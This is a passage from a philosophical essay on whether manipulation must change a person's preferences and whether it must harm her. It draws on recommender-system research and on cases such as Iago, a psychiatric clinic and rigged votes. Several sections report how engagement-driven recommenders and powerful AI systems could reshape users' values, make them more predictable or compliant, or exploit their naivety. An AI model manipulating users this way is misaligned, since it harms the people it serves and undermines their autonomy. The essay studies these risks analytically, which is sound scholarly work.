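Software that recommends films or news makes the problem practical, because it is designed to learn what people like and can also affect what they like. Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing which recommender to deploy also means implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in its users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives two reasons to expect a system to use this influence. A system trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to change users' preferences, and it can predict users better if it makes them more predictable. The paper adds that better predictions are hard to interpret, because the system may have learned about its users, they may have changed by themselves, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

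Stuart Armstrong gives the abstract version of the argument in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. Drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give people almost any values. If a powerful AI system has the task of satisfying human preferences and can also affect them, we should expect it to change them into ones it can easily satisfy.

He also proposes a test. Suppose a system could get someone to adopt goal *u*, on which it can score at most 10, or goal *v*, on which it can score 100. It will try to get her to adopt *v*. Multiplying every score for *u* by 20 doesn't change the best way to pursue *u*, but the system can now score 200 on it and will push her towards *u* instead. If the system had only been finding out which goal she already had, rescaling would make no difference. So when the values people end up with depend sensitively on details like the scaling of scores, something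 has gone wrong.

Armstrong then points out that the test fails if the system turns people into yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. Systems with very different scoring rules would all have a reason to do this, so the sensitivity the test is meant to detect disappears. Irving does something similar on a small scale if he makes Tonya doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. He has not given her a particular goal, but she will want whatever he recommends next.

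To measure manipulation in a running system, one has to decide what to count. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, use two measures on simulated users. The first is a manipulation score for a ranked list of items:

M = exp( max{(F<sub>U</sub> − F)/(F<sub>U</sub> + F), 0} + max{(C − C<sub>U</sub>)/(C<sub>U</sub> + C), 0} )

*F* is the share of the user's clicks that go to items she liked best at the start, and *C* is her average chance of clicking on an item. The subscript *U* marks the values for a benchmark ranking based on her initial preferences. The score therefore rises if the list draws more clicks than the benchmark or sends a smaller share of them to her initial favourites. Its lowest value is 1. The second measure, preference shift, compares her ranked favourites at the start with those after several rounds. It is 0 if the two rankings are identical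 and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) say that Zhu's group equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference". That description fits the second measure better than the first. Zhu and colleagues write that a recommender manipulates when it exploits psychological weaknesses and biases to improve its performance, and that manipulation happens when users' behaviour contradicts their initial preferences. Someone's behaviour can contradict her initial preferences without those preferences changing.

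Their first experiment illustrates this with simulated travellers who choose from lists of forms of transport that differ in time and price. The travellers prefer a fast, expensive option to a cheaper, slower one. Some lists also contain a decoy, which is similar to the cheap option but slower and more expensive, and so makes the cheap option look good. Other lists contain a medium option instead of the decoy. Travellers are less likely to look at items further down the list.

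| List | Position of the favourite | Average chance of a click | Share of clicks on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decoy | First | 25.6% | 49.9% |
| With decoy | Last | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Without decoy | First | 26.6% | 45.1% |
| Without decoy | Last | 26.6% | 21.4% |

Putting the favourite last cuts its share of clicks by about half whether or not there is a decoy, so most of that loss comes from its position. When there is a decoy, putting the favourite last also slightly raises the total number of clicks, which would give a platform a reason to do it. The travellers' underlying tastes for speed and cheapness are the same in all four rows, so if this is manipulation, manipulation doesn't have to change preferences.

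A recommender could also influence people by preventing their preferences from changing. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), an analysis of Amazon's book recommendations, says that changing preferences "could plausibly count as manipulation", but it sets out to measure how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. For example, a reader of thrillers might never move on to history because the site never shows her any. Her favourites stay the same, so her preference shift is 0, although the site has affected what she wants. To count this as changing her preferences, we would have to compare them with what they would otherwise have become, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

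### Experiments on preference change

These arguments assume that outsiders can change what people want, not only what they choose. Researchers cannot establish this by observing users on a platform, for the reason given above, so they have run experiments.

Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors ran three laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of them, people saw a rating that a system had supposedly predicted for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it themselves. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, so people who saw a high one tended to give higher ratings than people who saw a low one, even though they had all just watched the programme. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports that recommendations also influence economic behaviour, and studies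 whether displaying ratings differently can reduce the bias.

It is unclear how deep this effect goes. A viewer who gives four stars instead of three may have enjoyed the programme more, or she may have been unsure how to turn her enjoyment into a number and followed the suggestion. Choices raise a similar problem. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on the film website MovieLens, designed to separate the effect of information from that of exposure. Recommending films increased how often people watched them by more than exposure alone would explain. If someone watches a film because a recommendation persuaded her that she would enjoy it, her belief about the film has changed, but her taste in films may not have.

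Experiments on choice blindness bear more directly on preferences. In the original study, published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of the 354 switched trials, and in at most 26% when later reports of suspicion are included.

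That result shows that people can be mistaken about what they chose, but not whether their preferences changed. In a 2014 follow-up, people chose again between the same faces, and those who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tried the method on political attitudes. They asked 140 people for their opinions on current issues and secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the experimenters had asked to argue for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

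This is fairly good evidence that a covert influence can alter attitudes for at least a week, and that people help bring about the change by producing reasons for it. It is weaker evidence about basic preferences. The participants still believed they had given the altered answers, so the influence worked through a false belief about themselves. We do not know how many would have gone back to their original opinions if they had learned of the trick, as the driver turns round when she hears the road to Pinsk is open. And a week-old shift in a political opinion is a much smaller change than the one the dean made in Beth.

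### What would have to be added

Even if manipulators can change what people want, so can many others. The teacher changed what his bored pupil wanted by giving him a love of music, and friends come to share each other's tastes and loyalties. A definition that counted every significant change of preference as manipulation would include these cases. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it had no effect on students. Someone might also reasonably ask a recommender to make her more interested in mathematics.

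Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. To decide which changes are permissible, they look to people's meta-preferences, including those about how their preferences should form. They think people have strong reason to want that process to be free of manipulation, to be guided by their best interests and to serve their goals. But if we define manipulation as a change people would not permit, and explain what they would not permit partly as manipulation, the definition is circular. Franklin and colleagues offer no formal test that would avoid this.

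Their definition is also so broad that it makes the view easier to defend but less informative. If every liking and disliking is a preference, then Irving changes Tonya's preferences whenever he makes her feel guilty about doing Y. The claim that manipulation changes preferences then covers most of his tactics, but it no longer implies that he changed her in any deep way.

Requiring the influence to be secret is an obvious addition to the definition, but it wouldn't exclude most friends. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they have the preferences it gives them. Few people know how their friends shaped their tastes either, yet they don't usually conclude that their friends manipulated them. Requiring the influence to be nonrational as well wouldn't exclude the teacher, because the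 pupil came to love music mainly by listening to it, not by being argued into it. Requiring the influencer to intend the change would exclude most friends but not the teacher.

Crisp's test does better with these cases. If the pupil found out how his teacher had interested him in music, he would probably not mind, whereas the man in the advertising example might disown his wish to look younger. The test fails when the influence also changes what the target is prepared to accept. A member of a cult may know exactly how its leaders recruited him and approve of every step, because they taught him to. We could ask what he would have thought before they reached him, but children have no earlier standpoint, and their parents have to give them some values to start with.

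Researchers who want to build AI systems that do not manipulate people need a way to distinguish good advice from the manipulation of goals, and some of them now doubt that anyone has found a principled one. One proposal is to compare what a person wants after talking to the system with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. This would penalize the system for informing her, which is also the problem with judging a recommender by its users' initial preferences. A more generous baseline is what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But it is not obvious that such reflection would have a definite result, or that she would stay sane while doing it.

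Another proposal is that the system should give people relevant information without aiming at any particular effect on what they want. This matches a common feeling that an honest adviser leaves the decision to us. But explaining an unfamiliar idea well requires caring whether the listener understands it, and changing the explanation if she does not. Since new beliefs often bring new desires, an adviser who aims at understanding cannot be indifferent to all the effects of that understanding. Limiting the size of the system's effect would not help, because good advice can change a life as much as bad influence can.

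The doubters also argue that people tend to trace a manipulated choice to someone else's will and a free choice to their own, as though their own will had no outside causes. But all wants have causes, the doubters say, and the better we understand someone, the more of those causes we can find. They add that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they don't.

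This does not prove that the distinction is empty. A formula that a powerful system could not exploit has to meet a much higher standard than a distinction for use among people, who can judge most cases without a formula. Part of the difficulty disappears if we look only at basic preferences, which stay the same when someone learns that a shop or a road has closed. The hard cases are when true information or good company changes what someone ultimately cares about, and the amount of change is then very little help in identifying manipulation.

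If something other than a change in wants has to separate the cult from the music teacher, it may also make an act manipulative when nobody's wants have changed. Suppose the cult's leaders manipulated their recruit because they isolated him, exhausted him and hid what they were doing. They might instead have used the same methods to get a single donation from him, and he might have gone home with all his old values. The view that manipulation works by changing what people want implies that, in that case, they did not manipulate him.

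## The case that manipulation can leave preferences unchanged

The recruit who gives the cult one donation and goes home with his old values is invented, but there are many similar cases in plays, politics and family life. If even one of them is clearly manipulation, an influence can be manipulative without changing what its target wants. The cases also work by several different mechanisms, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to answer each case separately.

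### False beliefs

Few people would deny that Iago is a manipulator. In Shakespeare's play, he convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful by dropping hints and leaving her handkerchief where another man will find it. Othello kills her, then learns the truth about the handkerchief and kills himself in horror. His horror would be hard to explain if Iago had changed what Othello wanted for its own sake. Othello wanted a faithful wife all along, and Iago made him believe that he did not have one.

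Iago also works Othello into a jealous rage, and while it lasts Othello wants Desdemona dead. This desire depends on his belief that she is unfaithful and disappears with it. Someone who thinks manipulation works by changing wants could say that the new desire makes Iago a manipulator, but Iago would still have manipulated Othello if Othello had calmly sent Desdemona back to her father on the same false evidence.

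Claudia Mills offers an explanation of why a false belief can be enough. She wrote in 1995, in a passage quoted in Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A false belief moves the target by bearing on something the target already cares about. Iago's hints would have had no effect on a husband who did not care whether his wife was faithful. Manipulation of this kind therefore depends on the target's wants staying much as they were.

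Robert Goodin's test for manipulation, from his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, does not require a change in basic wants either. He asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would otherwise have chosen. Rational persuasion can also lead someone away from her first choice, but on Noggle's view it brings her choice closer to the facts and to her deepest values, while psychological manipulation moves it further from them. This comparison is easiest when her deepest values have stayed the same.

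Several definitions mention preferences but do not require them to change. Raz lists decisions and goals alongside preferences as things that manipulation may corrupt. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield (2020) defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to make someone "will/prefer/intend/act" differently, by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and let him deny them. Under this definition, changing only how the target acts would be enough. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions and instead lists features that make a case more or less typical. These include getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities and having unwanted effects on her, but not changing her preferences.

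These definitions show how people who have thought about manipulation use the word, but they do not prove that the usage is right. An opponent could reply that the lists are too long, and that Iago deceived Othello without manipulating him. This position is consistent, but it excludes one of the examples philosophers usually use to test their definitions.

### Changing the situation

Rudinow's 1978 paper suggests a different possibility. In its example, a man called Smith asks the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic to admit him, saying that he has had another terrible fight with his wife and will end up drunk and brawling if he isn't taken in. The officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith then says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back and explain that they talked him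 down from the tower. They suggest keeping him overnight, and the officer admits him.

Rudinow had no doubt that Smith manipulated both the police and the officer. Smith manipulated the police by making them falsely believe that he was a suicide risk. The officer, however, knew what Smith was doing, because Smith had told him in advance. The officer still thought that admitting Smith was a misuse of the clinic and still wanted to keep its beds for people who needed them, but Smith had left him no other workable choice. Noggle calls this situational manipulation, as opposed to psychological manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind.

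This example is hard to reconcile with Rudinow's view that the man at the fork does not manipulate the travellers because he leaves their goal unchanged. The officer's underlying goal does not change either. Rudinow could reply that Smith changed the officer's immediate aim, which had been to turn Smith away. But the man who invents an accident on the road to Pinsk also changes the driver's immediate aim, so this reply would greatly weaken the requirement that manipulation change what its target wants.

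Situational manipulation is common in politics. William Riker, in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), coined the word "heresthetic" for "structuring the world so you can win". For example, legislators who oppose a bill may attach a wrecking amendment, which makes the bill so unappealing that its supporters vote it down. The supporters want what they wanted before, but the bill no longer provides it.

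Other heresthetic tactics do not require anyone to vote differently. In one of Riker's cases, the chairperson of an aviation club arranged a series of votes about which planes to lease so that his favourite would win. As a simplified, invented example, suppose the club has three members and can lease one of three planes.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | A | B | C |
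| Second member | B | C | A |
| Third member | C | A | B |

The chair wants plane A, so he first has the club choose between B and C. B wins with his vote and the second member's. He then puts A against B, and A wins with his vote and the third member's. If he had started with A against B, A would have won and then lost to C. The order of the votes decides the result, even though everyone votes sincerely in both versions and nobody changes their ranking of the planes.

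Riker saw nothing wrong with this. No order of voting would have been neutral, so in his view the chair did not frustrate any settled will of the group. Noggle finds this argument less convincing when Riker extends it to gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts for partisan advantage. Even if no map is uniquely correct, some represent voters more fairly than others.

It is less clear whether these tactics are manipulation at all. Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone, which would exclude what Smith does to the officer. But Whitfield treats changing people's incentives, or the structure they act within, as a central type of manipulation. In his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle himself suggested that "maneuvering" was a better word for altering a person's circumstances. He later compared psychological manipulation to a trick and situational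 manipulation to a trap. A trap removes options, whereas a trick gets someone to choose one option without removing the others. A trap usually has to be hidden, and people may call it manipulation for that reason.

So someone who thinks manipulation requires a change of preference can reasonably answer that Riker and the clinic are cases of outmanoeuvring people rather than manipulating them. That answer doesn't work for Iago, because he influenced Othello's thinking.

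### Acting against one's own judgement

Suppose a child nags his father for an ice cream before dinner. The father thinks the boy should wait and tells him so. After twenty minutes, the father gives in, still thinking the boy should have waited. The child has not deceived him, and the father has not come to favour ice cream before dinner.

Philosophers call an action like the father's akratic, meaning that he acts against his own judgement of what is best overall. A person can choose what he judges to be worse in some respect without being akratic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Jimmy chooses one option, perhaps a rich chocolate dessert, over another that he judges to be healthier, perhaps a bowl of dry cereal. His choice makes sense if he thinks that pleasure matters more than health on this occasion, and it is akratic only if he thinks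 that, all things considered, he ought to have the cereal.

Noggle's Mistake Account, which he defends in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), uses this idea to connect trickery with pressure. A trickster gets his target to make the mistake of adopting a faulty mental state, while someone who applies manipulative pressure gets his target to make the mistake of acting akratically, against his own better judgment. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. If this is right, people can manipulate the father without changing what he wants or what he thinks he should do.

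The weak point is the claim that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it is not yet clear whether this claim will convince people, and he cites Cohen's book. Cohen has also replied to the account in a debate with Noggle in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

Some cases cause trouble for the claim. The father might decide that half an hour of peace is worth more than a good appetite at dinner, and buy the ice cream. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his physician may likewise judge that a good relationship with her is worth it. If these judgements are sensible, neither man has made an obvious mistake, but many people would still say that the child and the physician manipulated them. Noggle would have to find a hidden mistake or deny that the men were manipulated.

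This disagreement matters little for the first stipulation. If the father acts akratically, the nagging has changed what he does without changing his view of what is best. If he acts reasonably, the nagging has made refusing more unpleasant, and he has adjusted his plans accordingly. In both cases he still wants his son to eat dinner and likes peace and quiet.

### Motives the target already has

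Eric Cave defines motive manipulation as manipulation that works by engaging motives its target is not aware of having. He distinguishes these unconscious motives from "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something. He does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

Suppose a salesman notices that a customer becomes eager to please whenever an older man sounds disappointed in him. The customer does not know that he has never got over his late father's disapproval. The salesman lets a little disappointment into his voice, and the customer buys the more expensive car. The salesman used a need for approval that the customer already had, much as an advertiser can attach a product to its buyers' existing desires.

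The case depends on the motive already being there. Cave's definition also covers "crude behavioral conditioning" and "quasi-hypnotic techniques", and conditioning can give people motives they did not have before. An influence can also strengthen an old motive so much that it becomes hard to tell using it from creating a new one. If the salesman saw the customer every week for a year, he might make the customer much needier, though it would be hard to believe that a single afternoon had done so.

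### A platform that knows which products are glossy

Economists usually assume that people's preferences are stable, and some have modelled manipulation without giving up that assumption. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) describe an online platform that offers a user one product at a time. If she buys a product, her utility is *θ* − *p*, where *p* is the price and *θ* is 1 for a high-quality product and 0 for a low-quality one. This formula never changes, so she always wants good products at low prices.

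She cannot observe quality directly, so she learns it by using the product. Only a bad product ever gives her bad news, but it may start out "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at random, at an average rate *ρ*. After that, bad news arrives at an average rate *γ* and shows her that the product is bad.

As long as she hears nothing bad, the user becomes more confident. Her belief *μ* that the product is good rises according to the equation

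dμ = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ<sub>t</sub>)γ dt

where *λ<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the product, if it is bad, is still glossy. This is sensible reasoning. If bad news would probably have appeared by now, its absence is good evidence of quality, but if gloss could be hiding it, its absence means less. The user knows that some products are glossy and allows for this correctly.

The platform then sets the price equal to the probability she assigns to the product being good. If she thinks the chance is 60%, the platform charges 0.6, and she is just willing to pay.

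Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, the platform knows no more than the user and offers whichever product she rates highest until bad news arrives. In the second, it has data on similar customers and can tell which products look better at first than they are. Her only error is not realizing that the platform can tell, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

Suppose the user thinks that each product has a 60% chance of being good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. Only bad products can be glossy, so learning that a product is not glossy raises the probability that it is good from 60% to 75%.

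| What the platform offers first | True chance that it is good | Price | User's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product chosen without knowing about gloss | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A product it knows is not glossy | 0.75 | 0.6 | Gain of 0.15 |
| A product it knows is glossy | 0 | 0.6 | Loss of 0.6 |

The platform can therefore use the same information to help her or to exploit her, and its choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint her and stop earning money, so the platform steers her away from it. If the gloss lasts long, her confidence in a bad product will keep rising, and the platform can keep raising the price.

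The two main welfare results follow from this. When *ρ* is high enough, the platform's extra knowledge increases both its profits and the user's expected utility. When *ρ* is low enough, the platform's profits still increase, but the user's expected utility and the two parties' total welfare fall. When gloss lasts and the user starts out unsure about every product, a larger range of products can also make her worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy ones to choose from. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reports the same conclusions.

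The model shows that, in principle, a platform can greatly harm someone by manipulating her while her preferences stay fixed. Fixed preferences also let Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that harm without deciding whether her earlier or later preferences should count. But the model only assumes that preferences are fixed. Some of the examples that motivate the paper, such as addictive videos and advertisements timed for moments when people are vulnerable, might well change what people want, which the model cannot represent. Acemoglu and colleagues also reserve the term "behavioral manipulation" for changes in behaviour that are bad for the user, so they adopt the first stipulation without the second.

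Manipulation in this model also requires the user to be naive. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her highest-rated product as a warning, and the platform could not profit from its extra knowledge. Correcting her beliefs about the platform would protect her without changing her tastes.

### Addictive content and fixed tastes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) fixes preferences in a different way. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender cannot influence which she prefers. The recommender knows her preference and can show her comedy, drama or addictive content. She watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if she watches and 0 otherwise.

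It can achieve a perfect score either by always matching her preference, a policy Ward and colleagues call "helpful", or by always showing addictive content, which they call "manipulative". The manipulative policy controls what she watches but does not affect whether she prefers comedy or drama.

They use the example to explain intention. Roughly, a system intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the system, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the user were certain to watch whatever appeared, the recommender would have no reason to choose addictive content over anything else, so it intends her to watch. But a system can intend only outcomes that its decision can affect. The recommender's decision cannot affect her preference, so it cannot intend to change that preference.

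A safeguard that only protects people's preferences would miss this manipulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method scores a system as if preferences followed a natural course. Preferences already do so in this example, so the manipulative policy would keep its perfect score.

The example is weaker evidence about the concept of manipulation. Ward and colleagues label one policy manipulative without defining the word, and their account of intention does not distinguish the two policies, since the helpful one also aims to make the user watch. The example also depends on what "addictive" means, because someone who cannot stop watching seems to want to continue, at least in the way a smoker wants a cigarette. The user's preference stays fixed partly because the model includes only her taste in genres as a preference. If cravings count too, the recommender may have given her a new preference.

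### The false finale

A simpler invented case avoids this problem. Suppose a woman values an evening of reading at 8, an ordinary episode of her favourite series at 5 and its finale at 9. She expects an ordinary episode tonight and plans to read. The streaming service then falsely tells her that tonight's episode is the finale. She puts her book down and watches what turns out to be an ordinary episode.

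She expected 9 and got 5, but the more important comparison is with the 8 she would have got from reading, so she lost 3. The loss is the same whether we use her values from before the message, during the episode or the next morning. Unlike the user whose recommender changed her tastes, she has only one set of values by which to judge the evening.

The message did not have to convince her completely. If she gives probability *p* to tonight being the finale, watching is worth 5 + 4*p* to her on average, which exceeds 8 once *p* is above three quarters.

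Now suppose the message had been true. She would still have put the book down, and she would have gained 1. The true and false messages change her ranking of the evening's options in the same way, so that change cannot be what makes the false one objectionable. This counts against any view on which manipulation is a change in someone's overall preferences. A change in her basic preferences cannot be the fault either, because neither message affects them.

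The case also works without the lie, which matters because some people will say that the service lied to her but did not manipulate her, as Todd's travellers might say that the man at the fork duped them. Suppose instead that the service starts another episode every time one ends, and she keeps watching while thinking that she ought to go and read. She again gets 5 instead of 8, but believes nothing false.

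### The cases by sense of preference

The table shows which preferences changed in each of the cases so far, with Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, for comparison.

| Target | Revealed preference changed? | Overall preference changed? | Basic preference changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Yes | Yes | No, unless his rage counts |
| Clinic officer | Yes | Yes, once the police arrive | No |
| Aviation club members | No | No | No |
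| Father who gives in against his judgement | Yes | No | No |
| Father who decides that peace is worth it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer who wants approval | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Buyer steered to a glossy product | Yes | Yes | No |
| User who sees addictive content | Yes | Unclear | No, if cravings do not count |
| Viewer who expects the finale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on how one describes the options. The clinic officer reverses his ranking of "admit Smith" and "turn Smith away". But he may always have thought he should admit a man the police brought in as a suicide risk, in which case Smith only changed which of the officer's existing rankings applied. Similarly, legislators who vote down their own bill after a wrecking amendment had probably never supported the amended version.

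Much of the dispute is therefore about what "preference" means. An economist who infers preferences from choices can say that manipulation nearly always changes them, while a philosopher who means basic preferences can say that it often does not, even if the two agree about every row in the table.

Some of the disagreement remains after this. Someone who understands "preference" in the basic sense and still insists that manipulation must change preferences is making a substantial claim, because she has to say that Beth is the only target in the table who is clearly a victim of manipulation. She could call Iago a deceiver, Smith a schemer and the child a nuisance, but she would have to explain why so many people call what all three do manipulation. If she appeals to overall preferences instead, she can include Othello and the viewer. But she then has to exclude the father who gives in against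 his own judgement, and she still cannot use the change of preference to distinguish the lie about the finale from a truthful announcement.

People can also disagree about what basic preferences are. On the broad definition that Franklin, Ashton and colleagues use, Othello's rage and the viewer's craving probably qualify, and several answers in the last column change from no to yes. The disagreement is substantive if one thinks that passions and cravings belong to a person as fully as her considered aims do. But this view is harder to apply to the woman who believed in the finale, because she could have made her decision calmly.

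Another disagreement is over whether manipulation has to change what someone does. The "Daisy" advertisement, from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Suppose one voter already supported Johnson for his domestic policies, but the advertisement frightens her so much that she votes for him purely out of fear. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator can succeed by getting someone to do what she has reason to do for the wrong reason. On that view, the campaign may have manipulated her without changing any of her preferences, in any of the three senses. Goodin would disagree, because the voter voted as she would have anyway. Renzo's view fits the idea that manipulation interferes with how people decide, and Goodin's fits the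 idea that it is a way of exercising power over what they do.

### Costs of the stipulation

If manipulation can leave preferences unchanged, the term covers very different wrongs. The viewer needed the truth about tonight's episode. The father already knew the truth and needed his son to stop. Smith had told the clinic officer the whole plan, so more information would not have helped the officer, but a different admissions rule might have. Noggle asks whether psychological and situational manipulation are one phenomenon or only share a name.

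His Mistake Account gives a single explanation of trickery and pressure, but it doesn't obviously cover the clinic case. Smith arranged things so that admitting him became the rational choice, and the officer made no mistake in admitting him. The first stipulation doesn't exclude such cases by itself, but someone who adopts it can add a condition that does, such as requiring a fault in the target's reasoning.

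Anne Barnhill's suggestion about definitions makes this drawback less serious. She argues that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on what manipulation is matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that made someone complain and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. A regulator could then treat false announcements, endless autoplay and rigged votes separately. But the more we rely on these specific descriptions, the less the word "manipulation" adds. A company that reported a hundred cases of manipulation would tell readers very little until it explained what they were.

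The other cost is that a definition with this stipulation doesn't explain what is special about altered wants. It includes both the viewer and Beth and gives no reason to treat them differently, even though Beth has lost most of the standards by which she could complain and the viewer has kept hers. An author who adopts the stipulation can still recognize this difference, but has to explain it separately.

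Models with fixed preferences can obscure the difference between misleading a buyer and changing what she wants. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, gloss only hides poor quality, and a buyer who pays 0.8 for a worthless product loses 0.8. Suppose that after years of buying glossy products, she has come to love gloss for its own sake and would rather have an attractive gadget that breaks than a plain one that works. She would say she got exactly what she wanted, but the model would still record a loss of 0.8 because it counts only quality as valuable to her.

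## The case for a definition that ignores benefit to the target

The buyer who came to love gloss thinks she got what she wanted, but the economists' model records a loss. Under the second stipulation, whether the platform manipulated her does not depend on how she fared, so we can decide that without settling whether she or the model is right. This convenience is a weak reason to adopt the definition, but researchers who adopt it have given better ones.

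### Describing the act before judging it

In a 2014 essay, Allen Wood argued against building a moral judgement into the definitions of "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation". His example of such a definition is "murder" as wrongful homicide. Two people who disagree about whether a killing was wrong cannot use this definition to settle the matter, because they would have to know whether the killing was wrong before they could call it murder. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wood recommends "identifying objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve.

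To get a patient to agree to an operation, a surgeon tells her that 90% of patients survive it. If manipulation means wrongful influence, saying that he acted wrongly because he manipulated her only repeats that he acted wrongly. If it means, for example, using a bias someone has not noticed to steer her, his critics and defenders can agree that he manipulated her and then argue about whether he should have.

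Wood had earlier taken the same approach in his article *Exploitation*. He denied that exploitation is unjust by definition, and argued that a society could be fundamentally just and still pervasively exploitative. He still thought exploitation was nearly always bad, so a person can use a non-moralized definition without tolerating what it defines.

Cass Sunstein also defines manipulation before judging it in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He concludes that the word "manipulative", unlike "generous" or "cruel", does not include an evaluation, because a manipulative act might be good. For example, someone might manipulate his wife to reduce a serious risk to her health.

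Wood's argument does not establish the second stipulation by itself, because a definition can be non-moralized without being benefit-neutral, and the reverse. These four invented definitions show the possible combinations:

| Definition of manipulation | Moralized? | Benefit-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence that leaves the target worse off | No | No |
| Influence that wrongfully violates the target's right to decide for herself | Yes | Yes |
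| Influence that wrongfully leaves the target worse off | Yes | No |

Acemoglu and colleagues use a definition like the second, and they calculate the user's loss from her utility function without making any moral judgement, so Wood's complaint about circularity does not apply to them. His argument would extend to harm only if judging harm often required a moral judgement. Sometimes it does. For example, we have to know whether Alice owes Bob the golf clubs before we can say that keeping them harms him. But if a shop overcharges a customer by ten pounds, her loss is an objective fact of the kind Wood wants.

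His standard is also hard to meet fully. Suppose Irving makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this may not be manipulation if Y is seriously immoral, since her guilt would then be appropriate. So we may have to judge whether Y is immoral before we can classify what Irving did. That moral judgment is about Y rather than Irving's influence, so it doesn't make the argument circular.

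### Manipulation for the target's own good

The stipulation is supported more directly by cases in which manipulation helps its target. Suppose a teacher gets a student to take a difficult course by hinting that the student's older brother could never have managed it. The course opens up new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a case like this, and the one in which Irving keeps Tonya from returning to an abusive partner, to question whether manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. Both women benefit, yet it seems that helping them without manipulation would have been better.

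Two versions of Tonya's story show why this counts against putting benefit into the definition. In one, Irving gets her to stay away from her partner by talking to her honestly, and in the other by making her feel guilty. She is equally well off in both, so if the honest version is still better, the reason cannot be that it benefits her more. The guilt trip needs a justification that the honest talk does not, and the obvious one is that it kept her safe. It would be odd if her safety also showed that Irving had done nothing that needed justifying.

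Someone could accept this and still deny that Irving manipulated her. They might say he was only dishonest or interfering. But the abusive partner could use an identical guilt trip to get her back. If manipulation had to leave its target worse off, only the partner would have manipulated her, even though both had done the same thing to her reasoning.

We call a statement a lie whether or not it benefits the person who hears it. Sunstein describes how his mother told his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie. He has no doubt that it was a lie, though, and he can call it one without working out whether it made his father's last year happier.

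Benefits can also take years to appear. The student may build a career on the course, or the industry it prepared her for may collapse. If manipulation required a loss to the target, whether the teacher manipulated her in September might depend on the job market ten years later. A definition based on typical or likely effects, like Barnhill's, would avoid this particular problem.

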